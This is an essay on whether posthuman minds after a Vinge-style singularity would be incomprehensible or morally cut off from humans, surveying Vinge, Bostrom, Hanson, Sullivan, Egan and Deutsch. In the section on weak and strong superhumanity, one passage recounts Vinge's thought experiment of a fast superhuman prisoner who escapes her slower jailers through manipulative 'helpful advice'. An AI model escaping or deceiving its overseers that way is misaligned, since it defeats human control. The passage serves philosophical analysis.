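# Whether a technological singularity would be cut off from human concerns: Vinge's claim and its critics

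## What the singularity means and what it might cut humans off from

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and people's existing models of the future fail. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the word this sense. Much of the writing on the subject concerns how soon machines might overtake people and how fast they would advance after that. Vinge also thought that people as they now are could not understand the world after the singularity, and that their ideas of good and evil would not fit it. If he was right, humanity may be about to create successors whose lives it cannot understand or judge.

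### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not smooth. The function 1/x is smooth for every positive x, but it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. Physicists also use the word for the center of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down.

The earliest known record of anyone applying the word "singularity" to human history is in *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary technical progress. Vinge read the remark that way when he quoted it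 decades later, and he added that for him the creation of superhuman minds was the essence of the singularity.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out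 that condition when they quote him. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Vinge brought the word and the mechanism together in January 1983, in an opinion column for the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he described the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made a fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and continued: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

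He described four routes by which this might happen:

- Computers: engineers build a machine that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Networks: a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces: the link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology: scientists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

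Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, so he based his dates on the steady growth of computing power. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

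People usually picture the first route, an AI project. Vinge thought that networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, might well be an easier route, because the hardest problems of building a mind have already been solved in humans. An AI project would separate people from machines, whereas interfaces or biology would divide humanity, changing some people or their children and leaving everyone else as they were. In either case, a *posthuman* is a being that descends from humans, by biology or by technology, and is no longer human. The people who might be unable to understand posthumans are unaltered, present-day humans.

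### Three claims under one word

By the late 1990s the word "singularity" had spread well beyond Vinge's use of it. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes an attempt to define it more precisely. In 1998 Hanson, an economist, invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, observed that people used "singularity" for at least three things: technical progress so fast that its curve looks vertical, the arrival of superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true but the future proved predictable, Vinge would say that there had been no singularity or that he had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but he thought that people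 who left it open would misunderstand each other. He also regretted that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking further. In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list the year before, he had proposed using "singularity" for the acceleration and "the horizon" for the limit of prediction.

Vinge did not accept the division of labor. In his reply, he treated vertical progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and said that a prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, not that anything becomes infinite. He summarized his position by saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that its existence would yield progress "qualitatively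 less understandable than advances of the past".

That is much milder than some of his other statements. Elon University's profile of Vinge quotes him telling the writer Kevin Kelly that he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". An argument strong enough to support "less understandable" may be far too weak to support "completely unknowable", so the strength of Vinge's case that the change would be beyond human comprehension depends on which claim he has to defend.

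Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity". One of them, the inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, is nearly the reverse of the popular idea. He placed Vinge under "prediction horizon" and found that the major groups were still the three Bostrom had identified.

The confusion has practical effects now that the subject is no longer remote. In December 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of their research, which is close to the activity Good's argument depends on. The laboratories' leaders differ on whether to call this the singularity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, though he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder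 of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its foothills. Altman's remark, at least, is about pace. A curve that can still be extended is almost the opposite of a horizon at which models fail, so Altman could be right even if Vinge is wrong. There is a separate dispute over whether AI research will accelerate itself until it becomes Good's explosion. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the necessary growth assumptions are undersupported, while Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have defended the hypothesis.

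### Four ways to lose touch

Whether posthumans would be cut off from human concerns depends on the third of Bostrom's claims, unpredictability, and on what Vinge and later writers built upon it. But "cut off" is as loose a phrase as "singularity". Someone who uses it may have in mind a failure of understanding, of prediction, of evaluation or of authority. (Roden's disconnection thesis adds a technical sense of its own, which concerns how posthumans would come to live independently of human society.)

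| What fails | What would then be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Humans could not grasp what posthumans think, or why they act as they do. | Two groups of posthumans quarrel over an issue that no human can state, because no human mind can hold the concepts involved. |
| Prediction | Humans could not foresee, even roughly, what posthumans will do. | Nobody can say whether the posthumans will leave the Earth, dismantle it or ignore it. |
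| Evaluation | Humans could not tell whether posthuman lives and the posthuman world are good, even after seeing how they turned out. | Ten thousand posthumans merge into one mind, and humans cannot decide whether they have watched a wedding or a massacre. |
| Authority | What matters to posthumans would give humans no reason to act, or what matters to humans would give posthumans none. | Posthumans want Jupiter's moons kept in a certain pattern. Humans see perfectly well that they want it, and have no reason to help. |

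Even if posthumans would be incomprehensible, it takes a further premise to conclude that nobody could predict them. It takes another to conclude from their unpredictability that human morality would not apply to them, and a third to conclude from that that their concerns would have nothing to do with humanity's.

It is possible to predict something without understanding it. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years, with no physical theory of the Moon's motion. One kind of mind can also predict another without understanding it. A cat that waits by the door at six every evening is predicting its owner's return, though it has no notion of a job, a salary or a train. Such predictions are fragile, since the cat will be wrong on the day its owner takes a job abroad, and it will not know why. Still, the argument that posthumans would be unpredictable because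 they would be incomprehensible depends on the premise that humans can predict only what they can explain, and people predict many things every day that they cannot explain. Understanding does not guarantee prediction either. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now.

People can also evaluate outcomes they could not have predicted. A farmer in 1700 could not have foreseen surgery under anesthesia, but if someone had shown him an operation with it and an operation without it, he would have known at once which was better, because he already had the standard for judging them. Similarly, people who have no idea whether a posthuman world will contain enormous suffering may be quite certain that enormous suffering would be bad.

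Unpredictability can still block a decision about whether to create posthumans, even if people can tell good from bad, because they have to decide beforehand, and a moral standard is of little use then if nobody can say which outcomes to apply it to. Vinge (1993) made a more fundamental claim in *Technological Singularity*, another version of the symposium paper, which held that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". He saw the problem as lying in the frame itself, so better forecasts would not solve it. To reach this claim from unpredictability alone, one would have to add that human moral ideas apply only to the kinds of minds and lives in which they developed. That may be true, but it is a claim about ethics that no fact about forecasting establishes.

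The last step, from evaluation to authority, is perhaps the easiest to take without noticing. When a patient has been unresponsive for months, her doctors and family may be unable to tell whether her continued life is good for her. They agonize because her good still concerns them and they cannot find out what it requires. Humans might be in the same position with posthumans, sure that something was at stake in their lives but unable to say what. To think that this inability would release humans from all concern, one must hold that a value binds only those who can appreciate it, and the patient's case counts against that.

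Authority can also be in doubt when everything else is in order. An angler who ties good flies understands a fair amount about what a trout wants, predicts what it will do, and can tell whether it is thriving. The trout's wants move him only as a means of catching it. He may still have a reason to care about them for the trout's sake, and people who object to fishing think he does. Authority depends on whether such a reason exists, so a posthuman's indifference to human concerns would not settle whether they had authority for it. Each direction also needs separate treatment, because humans could have reasons to care for posthumans who had none to care for them, as parents have duties to a newborn who does not yet have duties to anyone.

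## Vinge's case that the change would be beyond human comprehension

Vinge argued chiefly for two of the four ways of losing touch. The first was that human understanding would fail, which he and his critics came to call the unknowability claim. He based it on a comparison with animals and on the experience of science-fiction writers who tried to imagine the future. The second was that human ideas of good and evil would no longer fit. This argument, which most summaries leave out, comes at the end of the 1993 paper and concerns what would become of ethics if minds could copy themselves and merge.

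### Animals, people and a fast dog

When a species of animal meets a new problem, it often has to wait for natural selection to solve it, as some variants survive and others die. People can simulate the problem in their heads, for example by picturing a branch breaking before they climb onto it. Vinge thought this lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would take humanity into a regime as different from its past as human life is from the life of the lower animals. When he considered what the world would be like a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, he said he could offer only analogies, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

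Vinge compared humans with animals partly to show how fast things would change. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes from his later essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, he argues that early humans could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals, so machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals might set off similar runaway change. But he also used the comparison to suggest that humans would be as lost in the new world as animals are in the human one. Speed alone cannot support that, because people could not keep up if a century of history took place in an afternoon, but they could read about it afterward.

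Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing about whether such minds could be confined. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could lock up superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and safely use their results. In response, Vinge imagined a prisoner shut in a house with a thin data link to jailers who thought a million times more slowly than she did. One minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for her, enough time to think of "helpful advice" that would also set her free. He called a mind like the prisoner's, human-like but faster, *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* would be a mind of a different and greater kind. To show that speed alone could not produce this second kind, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He plainly thought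 it would not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

Weak superhumanity, in which a mind like ours simply runs faster, poses no great problem of comprehension. A human mind running a million times too fast might write more in a weekend than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a reader could follow any page of it because the thoughts would be of a human kind. Vinge put the simplest kind of upload, a human mind copied into a computer and run faster, in this class. In a message that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) wrote that such uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", although outsiders would still face a form of superhumanity. In 1993 he complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought people would make better guesses about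 the posthuman world by thinking about the strong kind.

The thought experiment shows that extra time cannot always make up for a missing capacity, but not that humans are missing one. Dogs have no language and little ability to think abstractly. Hanson replied to Vinge that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. To answer him, Vinge would have had to name a capacity that humans lack and that posthuman thought depends on as human thought depends on abstraction. He never did, and perhaps he could not have, since on his own view people would be unable to grasp it.

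### The opaque wall

Vinge had first met the problem as a writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to the human level. When he proposed a sequel about a human with the same enhancement, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, turned it down and told him that no one, including Vinge, could write that story. A human author can imagine what the chimpanzee has gained because the author already has human intelligence, but has nothing to draw on when imagining an enhanced human.

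By 1993 Vinge thought that all "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out what technology may do, had run into the same difficulty. These writers had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years in the future and tell stories about people in the meantime. Now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even interplanetary empires, and not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to posthumans, presumably because any civilization able to build one would have built superhuman minds first. In a comment added to the paper in 2003, Vinge said that space adventures could be classified by how their writers got around the problem, and that writers had various ways of denying that superhuman machines were possible or of keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

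The wall that writers met is fairly weak evidence for the unknowability claim, because inventing what a character thinks and does takes much more than understanding it. Nobody in 1600 could have written a convincing account of Newton's reasoning about gravity, yet students now follow it at school. The wall shows that people cannot produce superhuman thoughts in advance, but the unknowability claim depends on whether they could follow such thoughts once somebody had explained them.

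### Why good and evil might not fit

In his ethical argument, Vinge supposed that people could tailor the singularity and attain their most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and the memory of their origins would temper whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to stay as they are would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Everyone could live as long as the universe lasts. Even in this brightest of worlds, he wrote, the philosophical problems become intimidating. The argument therefore does not depend on machines being hostile or on anyone making a mistake.

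Vinge's argument depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that a channel can carry in a given time. Elsewhere in the paper he discussed implants that would link brains to computers. Even a hundred bits per second would be of great use to some stroke patients, while a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, including rates far above those of speech or writing. Once the link between two minds is fast enough, each can take over parts of the other, and the boundary between them becomes a matter of degree. Minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. But the "classical frame of good and evil", as Vinge understood it, assumes isolated and unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. He concluded that the posthuman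 era would be essentially strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly" people brought it about.

Vinge gave no worked cases, but they are easy to construct. Suppose a posthuman commits a fraud and then divides into three, and one of the three merges with a neighbor who knew nothing about it. Human ideas of guilt require someone who is the same person as the culprit, and none of the resulting beings quite is. Or suppose a copy that has existed for an hour sends its memories back to the original and shuts itself down. It is unclear whether the copy has died or only finished a task. Promises, inheritance, privacy and voting all raise similar puzzles. People already treat the two halves of a human brain as one person, not as two parties with duties to each other, partly because a thick bundle of nerve fibers connects them.

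Vinge did not think such a world had to be cruel. He attached to his 1998 replies a short essay, written in 1996 for a British science-fiction convention, that looked for precedents. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, so the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. Business corporations compete, merge and break up, and very few of the people in them die as a result. He imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which a vast mind might form to work on an extremely hard problem and later break down into smaller souls, some perhaps only as large as a person. He still found the picture frightening, because it undermined the idea of a lasting self, which is fundamental to most people's existence.

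The bandwidth argument fits oddly with the opaque wall, because it describes posthuman minds in a way that people can follow. If nothing could be known about posthumans, nobody could know that they would merge. The argument also doesn't really need strong superhumanity, although Vinge listed copying and merging among the essential features of strongly superhuman minds. An upload of an ordinary person would be no wiser than the original, but making a thousand copies of it would raise the same questions about guilt and voting. So someone who rejects the unknowability claim altogether still has to deal with the bandwidth argument.

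The argument's scope is less clear. It applies most strongly to moral ideas that depend on counting persons or tracking them over time. The idea that agony is bad does not obviously depend on either. If two minds in agony merge, there may be no fact about whether one being or two is suffering, but whatever remains is still in agony and badly off.

### Living forever

Vinge saw the same problem within a single life. He argued that a mind whose capacity never grows cannot live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a tape loop and would hardly resemble a person. This may also be why he expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" within weeks, since at a million times human speed, three weeks would feel like more than fifty thousand years. To live indefinitely, a mind has to grow. The later mind would have everything the original had and vastly more,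 and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have for its original self once it had grown great enough and looked back.

In 1998 Vinge wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater. He did not object to this, and meant only that immortality was not quite the goal it had once seemed.

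He used a related idea to defend the word "singularity" against those who preferred "horizon". A horizon recedes as a traveler approaches, and the traveler stays the same person. In a second message to the list, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) compared the coming change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The child in a sense contains the embryo, but the change seemed to him too large to call the child an enhanced embryo. He granted that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon, and that someone who took part in the change might, as he put it, take it in stride. This limits the unknowability claim to people who stay as they are.

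The embryo is a weak parallel because it has no memories to hand on, whereas an immortal would remember being small. A woman of sixty has little in common with the girl she was at five, and would find the girl's worries about a lost toy trivial in anyone else, yet she may well think of the girl with tenderness. Vinge's question is fair, but the ordinary experience of growing up suggests that fellow-feeling can survive a good deal of growth, although nobody has experienced growth on the scale he had in mind.

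### What he expected to survive

In the same paragraph in which he gave up the classical frame, Vinge wrote that some notions of ethics would apply in the new era. He thought the posthuman world would fit a larger tradition of change and cooperation, perhaps older than biological life, and that research into fast communication between minds would make its ethics clearer. So far he could see only glimmerings of them. One was that there might be rules for distinguishing self from other by the bandwidth of the connection. Another was the Meta-Golden Rule, which he credited to I. J. Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

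The ordinary golden rule works best among rough equals, who can return a kindness or an injury. Under Good's version, which applies between unequals, humans would treat animals as they hope posthumans will treat humans, and posthumans would treat humans as they would wish to be treated by something greater still. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe it because the payoff is so hard to state in game-theoretic terms. A mouse cannot return the favor to a person who spares it, and a posthuman would gain nothing by rewarding that person for the mouse's sake. The rule appealed to Vinge because, if humans managed to follow it, that would be some indication of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

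Vinge never traced I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" to its source. He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s, but when he asked for help online, people could point him only to related work, such as Andrew Haley's and G. Harry Stine's writings on "metalaw", a body of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials. The reprint with his 2003 comments still includes his note that he cannot find the reference.

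Vinge also thought that much of what people value need never be lost, and he named knowledge, memory and thought. He therefore did not claim that posthumans would be completely cut off from human concerns, since they would still have things that humans prize, even if humans could not understand what they did with them. However, he did not list loyalty or fairness, which are among the values that depend most on there being separate people.

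### The 1998 exchange

In 1998, Hanson invited Good and the physicist Freeman Dyson, among others, to comment on the singularity. Vinge had ended his paper by quoting, with approval, Dyson's description of God as mind grown beyond human comprehension. Neither Good nor Dyson replied. Respondents included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, Bostrom, and Hanson himself. After Vinge answered them, the discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, where it was open to anyone from September 6 to 20.

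Vinge noticed that the disagreement had shifted. In earlier conversations, people had most often doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This group objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He fell back on a mild version of the claim, which held only that superhuman progress would differ in kind from earlier progress and be "less knowable", and he said he still found this version very credible. For the strong version, he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only some points that gave him an intuition. He apologized that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, in particular on analogies with distributed computer systems. This is awkward for anyone defending unknowability, since the intuition rests on a guess about minds that are supposed to be unknowable.

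Vinge also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found it increasingly plausible to take a more "level-headed" view, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Most human mental activity is already unconscious, and people rely on it for many things, including creativity. A superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vast numbers of lower-level processes would sift and correlate information, and a top-level agent would use the results to make decisions. That agent might not seem much deeper than a human, though the whole system would be far more creative and competent.

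If that is right, people could talk with a posthuman and get sensible answers, but it could not explain to them where its ideas came from. It might not know itself, much as people recognize a friend's face without knowing how they do it. This is much less alarming than the goldfish comparison, because people might still understand the posthuman's aims even if they could not understand its methods.

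On the second day of the open discussion, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge did not seem to mean "unknowable" literally, although he "for some reason still likes to use that word", and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He then turned to timing, which he saw as the remaining dispute. Most thoughtful people, he said, would agree that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might be very hard for anyone now to envision. Vinge's radical claim, in Hanson's view, was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

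Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it to shut down analysis. Vinge did not quite do so, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans and that, if the transition were gradual, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He presumably did not believe, then, that all such speculation was worthless.

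### Applied theology

Vinge's fiction already described people studying what they could not fully understand. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy is divided into zones that limit how intelligent the minds within them can be. Superhuman beings called Powers live in the outermost zone. Civilizations in the zone below deal with them, and scholars known as applied theologians study them. These scholars have some useful knowledge of how Powers behave toward lesser beings, including that most Powers fall silent after some years, but they do not know why.

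Vinge told the 1998 commentators that he had designed the zones to try out different possibilities. The zones are also a science-fiction writer's device for keeping superhuman minds away from the places where most of the story happens. The novel allows for more extreme ignorance too. Vinge suggested that people might not recognize a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for a force of nature, and he gave the zones themselves as an example.

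### Later statements

After the concessions of 1998, Vinge presented the idea in both mild and strong versions. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) kept to the mild version, saying that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to the strong version, saying that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this made long-term thinking impractical in a future with a singularity, almost by definition, and spent the rest of the talk on futures without one.

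In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) asked whether people now knew more about what the world would be like after the singularity. He answered "no", because the intelligence of the top players would be beyond us. He still thought the rise of humans was the most recent parallel, and said it had certainly been unknowable to earlier animals. But he now thought a closer match might be the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago. If so, posthumans would be strange because there would be many kinds of mind, and some of them might be close to human. He also thought posthumans would have a reason to keep ordinary people around, because disasters can happen to any being and humans are "the all-purpose backup".

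Vinge became more conservative on ethics. In *time will tell*, an interview that followed the publication of his novel *The Children of the Sky*, Marshall asked him whether the new technologies would make human moral systems look pathetic. Vinge answered that he was very attached to some fairly conventional notions of right and wrong, and hoped that they would apply, "perhaps in some generalized form", in larger domains. He thought that recasting ethics for changeable minds was a project that extended beyond the normal human horizon, but that people were at the beginning of it. This view was gentler than his 1993 one, although he told Marshall that his overall opinion had not changed much over the years.

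In the same interview, Vinge gave his clearest description of how the singularity might seem to people living through it. If it came from enhancing people, he said, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved, and find it as obvious as balancing a checkbook had been a few weeks before. If it came through machines alone, he expected breakthroughs that no ordinary human would understand.

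### What the argument has to assume

The unknowability claim, in its strong version, needs four premises:

1. **Technology will produce strongly superhuman minds.** Human-like minds that merely run faster would outpace people without being incomprehensible to them.
2. **Those minds will shape the world.** If they stayed few or kept to themselves, people could still understand most of what went on around them.
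3. **Unaltered people lack a capacity that nothing can replace.** More time, better teaching, cooperation among many people and explanations from the posthumans themselves would all have to fail. Vinge's support for this is the comparison with animals, and it is the premise for which he admitted having no decisive argument.
4. **The gap covers what matters most.** People would have to be unable to grasp what posthumans want and how they live, as well as how their technology works. A superhuman with a human-sized self at the top might not meet this condition.

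The claim that good and evil would not fit needs a different set:

1. **Posthumans would commonly copy, merge and resize themselves.** The ability to do so is not enough, since they might prefer firm boundaries for the sake of privacy or security.
2. **Human morality presupposes separate and lasting minds throughout.** If only some parts of it do, such as guilt and promising, the rest could still apply.
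3. **People could not extend their moral ideas to cover the new cases.** Vinge's remarks about a generalized right and wrong suggest that he was far from sure of this.

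## The reply that a general mind can understand any other

Several of Vinge's critics hold that a mind capable of abstract reasoning can, given time and memory, understand anything that any mind can. On this view, called *universality*, unaltered people aren't missing any capacity that can't be replaced. Hanson and Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, argued for it in the 1998 exchange. The novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch later defended much the same view.

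### Why goldfish do not understand people

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison treats intelligence as a scale on which no creature can understand another far above it. Researchers in language, logic and computation had instead found a sharp division between general systems and restricted ones. Traffic lights can give only a few signals, while a language with a grammar can express indefinitely many claims. In Hanson's view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, and presumably they do not understand other goldfish either. Their failure is therefore poor evidence about a creature that can think abstractly. Hanson suggested that humans crossed the division when they acquired general language, perhaps to keep track of who said what about whom in large tribes.

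If he is right, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Hanson allowed that the most competitive future minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed. But he saw little reason to think people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone else, and pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

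*Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) argues that people can already imagine many kinds of mind using existing concepts. They cannot work out how all of these would interact, so their foresight gradually fails, as it usually does. Anyone who believes in incomprehensible minds must also hold that, long before the world has produced all the kinds people can imagine, it will start producing creatures that nobody can now imagine, and that these will be the important ones. Hanson admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation. That is a fair description of the evidence, since the division between general and restricted systems is well established for formal languages and computers, but it is a conjecture that human thought is general in the same sense. Understanding the general nature of a mind is also less than following its thoughts, just as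 a taxpayer may know what a tax court does and still be unable to follow its ruling.

If human intelligence is enough to understand everything, that may seem a suspicious coincidence, since our ancestors became just clever enough to farm and build cities. A defender of universality can answer that the capacity for abstraction made farms and cities possible, so the first species to cross that threshold would also be the first to build a civilization and wonder about its limits. This answer removes the coincidence, but it would explain the human position equally well if there were higher thresholds that humans had not reached.

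### Faster machines and wristwatches

Sullivan's argument relied more directly on computing. He compared a person and a superhuman mind to two computers, one with four kilobytes of memory and the other with sixteen megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought believing in such a gap above humanity was a matter of faith. A superhuman might find every theorem people have proved over the millennia obvious from birth. But it would start further along the branches of the same tree, and a broad-minded person with enough time could still follow it. He added that he might never know if he was wrong.

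Sullivan pressed the point against people who expected superhuman minds to come from AI in *Re: The Singularity* (1998), a message to the Extropians list. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, since otherwise a computer might never match it. He argued that a machine intrinsically beyond human understanding would have to be doing something beyond computation, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that made the machine seem possible. He summarized the argument as "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He also admitted he had forgotten what the proofs in this area state, and called the opposing view only "slightly incoherent".

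Egan, whose novels are full of minds that run as software, illustrated the same threshold with computers in the *Aurealis* interview (2009). He said his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell people, but people could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". He also thought most "advanced" ideas were less difficult than they seem, and remarked that plenty of card games have more complex rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity. But he allowed that people now might struggle to relate at all to what future lives feel like from the inside.

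Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gave the most developed version of this reply in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that can be explained. He argues that systems often become universal through a small change made for a narrower purpose. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers unless their users keep inventing new symbols, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number, so no later reform could extend the range. Deutsch thinks the same is true of explanation, so that once a mind can create explanations without a built-in limit, there is no higher kind of mind for it to become.

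Deutsch then considers the claim that some truths lie beyond people. If the obstacle is speed or memory, people can build machines to supply what they lack. If no machine could help, he thinks the claim amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he likens to an appeal to the supernatural. He applies this argument to Vinge's singularity and concludes that there can be no superhuman minds as such, only the existing kind of thinking done faster and with more memory. He also concludes that artificial scientists will never use concepts that humans are inherently unable to understand.

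Deutsch moves too quickly on both sides of the dilemma. Something can have a good explanation that only some kinds of mind can understand. Goldfish, for example, cannot understand why there are tides. To rule out such a limit for humans, Deutsch has to assume that they are already universal, which is the point in dispute. And if the extra memory must be wired into someone's brain, that person is already on one of Vinge's own routes to superhumanity. External aids such as notebooks leave a person unaltered, so the case that unaltered people can understand any other mind depends on how much they can do with such aids.

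The reply also has an awkward consequence for differences between people. The notes to *Ted Chiang's Understand*, an episode of the podcast DYEL, raise the question of whether the dumbest person a listener knows could really make new advances in quantum physics. Deutsch would say yes, since he attributes such differences to knowledge and interest rather than to the brain itself. Anyone who has taught physics has met students who wanted to learn it, worked hard and still failed. They don't refute him, because they didn't have centuries to spend, but they show that being able to understand something in principle may be of little use to a particular person.

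### What a universal machine can do

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Different tables could make the machine do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names.

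Turing then showed how to build a single machine that can do the work of all the others. Since a rule table is finite, one can write it out as a string of symbols and put it on the tape as data. Call the machine to be copied M, its written description ⟨M⟩, and its input x. The *universal Turing machine* U reads the description, finds the rule that applies, updates its own copy of M's tape, and repeats the process. In symbols,

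U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x)

for every machine M and every input x, and if M would never stop, U never stops either. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out U's rules. If a posthuman mind is a computation, then a sufficiently patient person with a sufficiently large notebook could reproduce everything it does. Turing's proof does not establish that minds are computations, but people who expect superhuman software can hardly deny it.

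This does limit what posthumans could do. Turing proved, for example, that no machine can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and a posthuman made of computation would have the same limit. Vinge did not dispute this. He told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers, though the idea no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

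However, carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with only twenty-two rules. With enough tape, it could run the thoughts of any posthuman that is a computation, yet nobody would say that the rules understand anything. A person who applied them by hand might understand no more. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and so gives sensible written answers in a language he does not know. Searle was arguing that computers do not understand, and many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still does not know what the conversation is about. Similarly, someone who worked through a posthuman's thoughts in a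 notebook might not understand the mind she was running.

The proof also places no limit on time or paper. Suppose a posthuman performs a thousand trillion elementary operations a second. A person who completed one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thought.

Turing's theorem therefore cannot support the universality argument by itself. Egan wrote that minds share a "basic set of general-purpose tools", and the better evidence for universality is what people have done with those tools. People have learned to think about curved space and infinite sets, which their ancestors had no use for, and they did so by understanding these things rather than by simulating someone else's brain.

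### A proof of one billion steps

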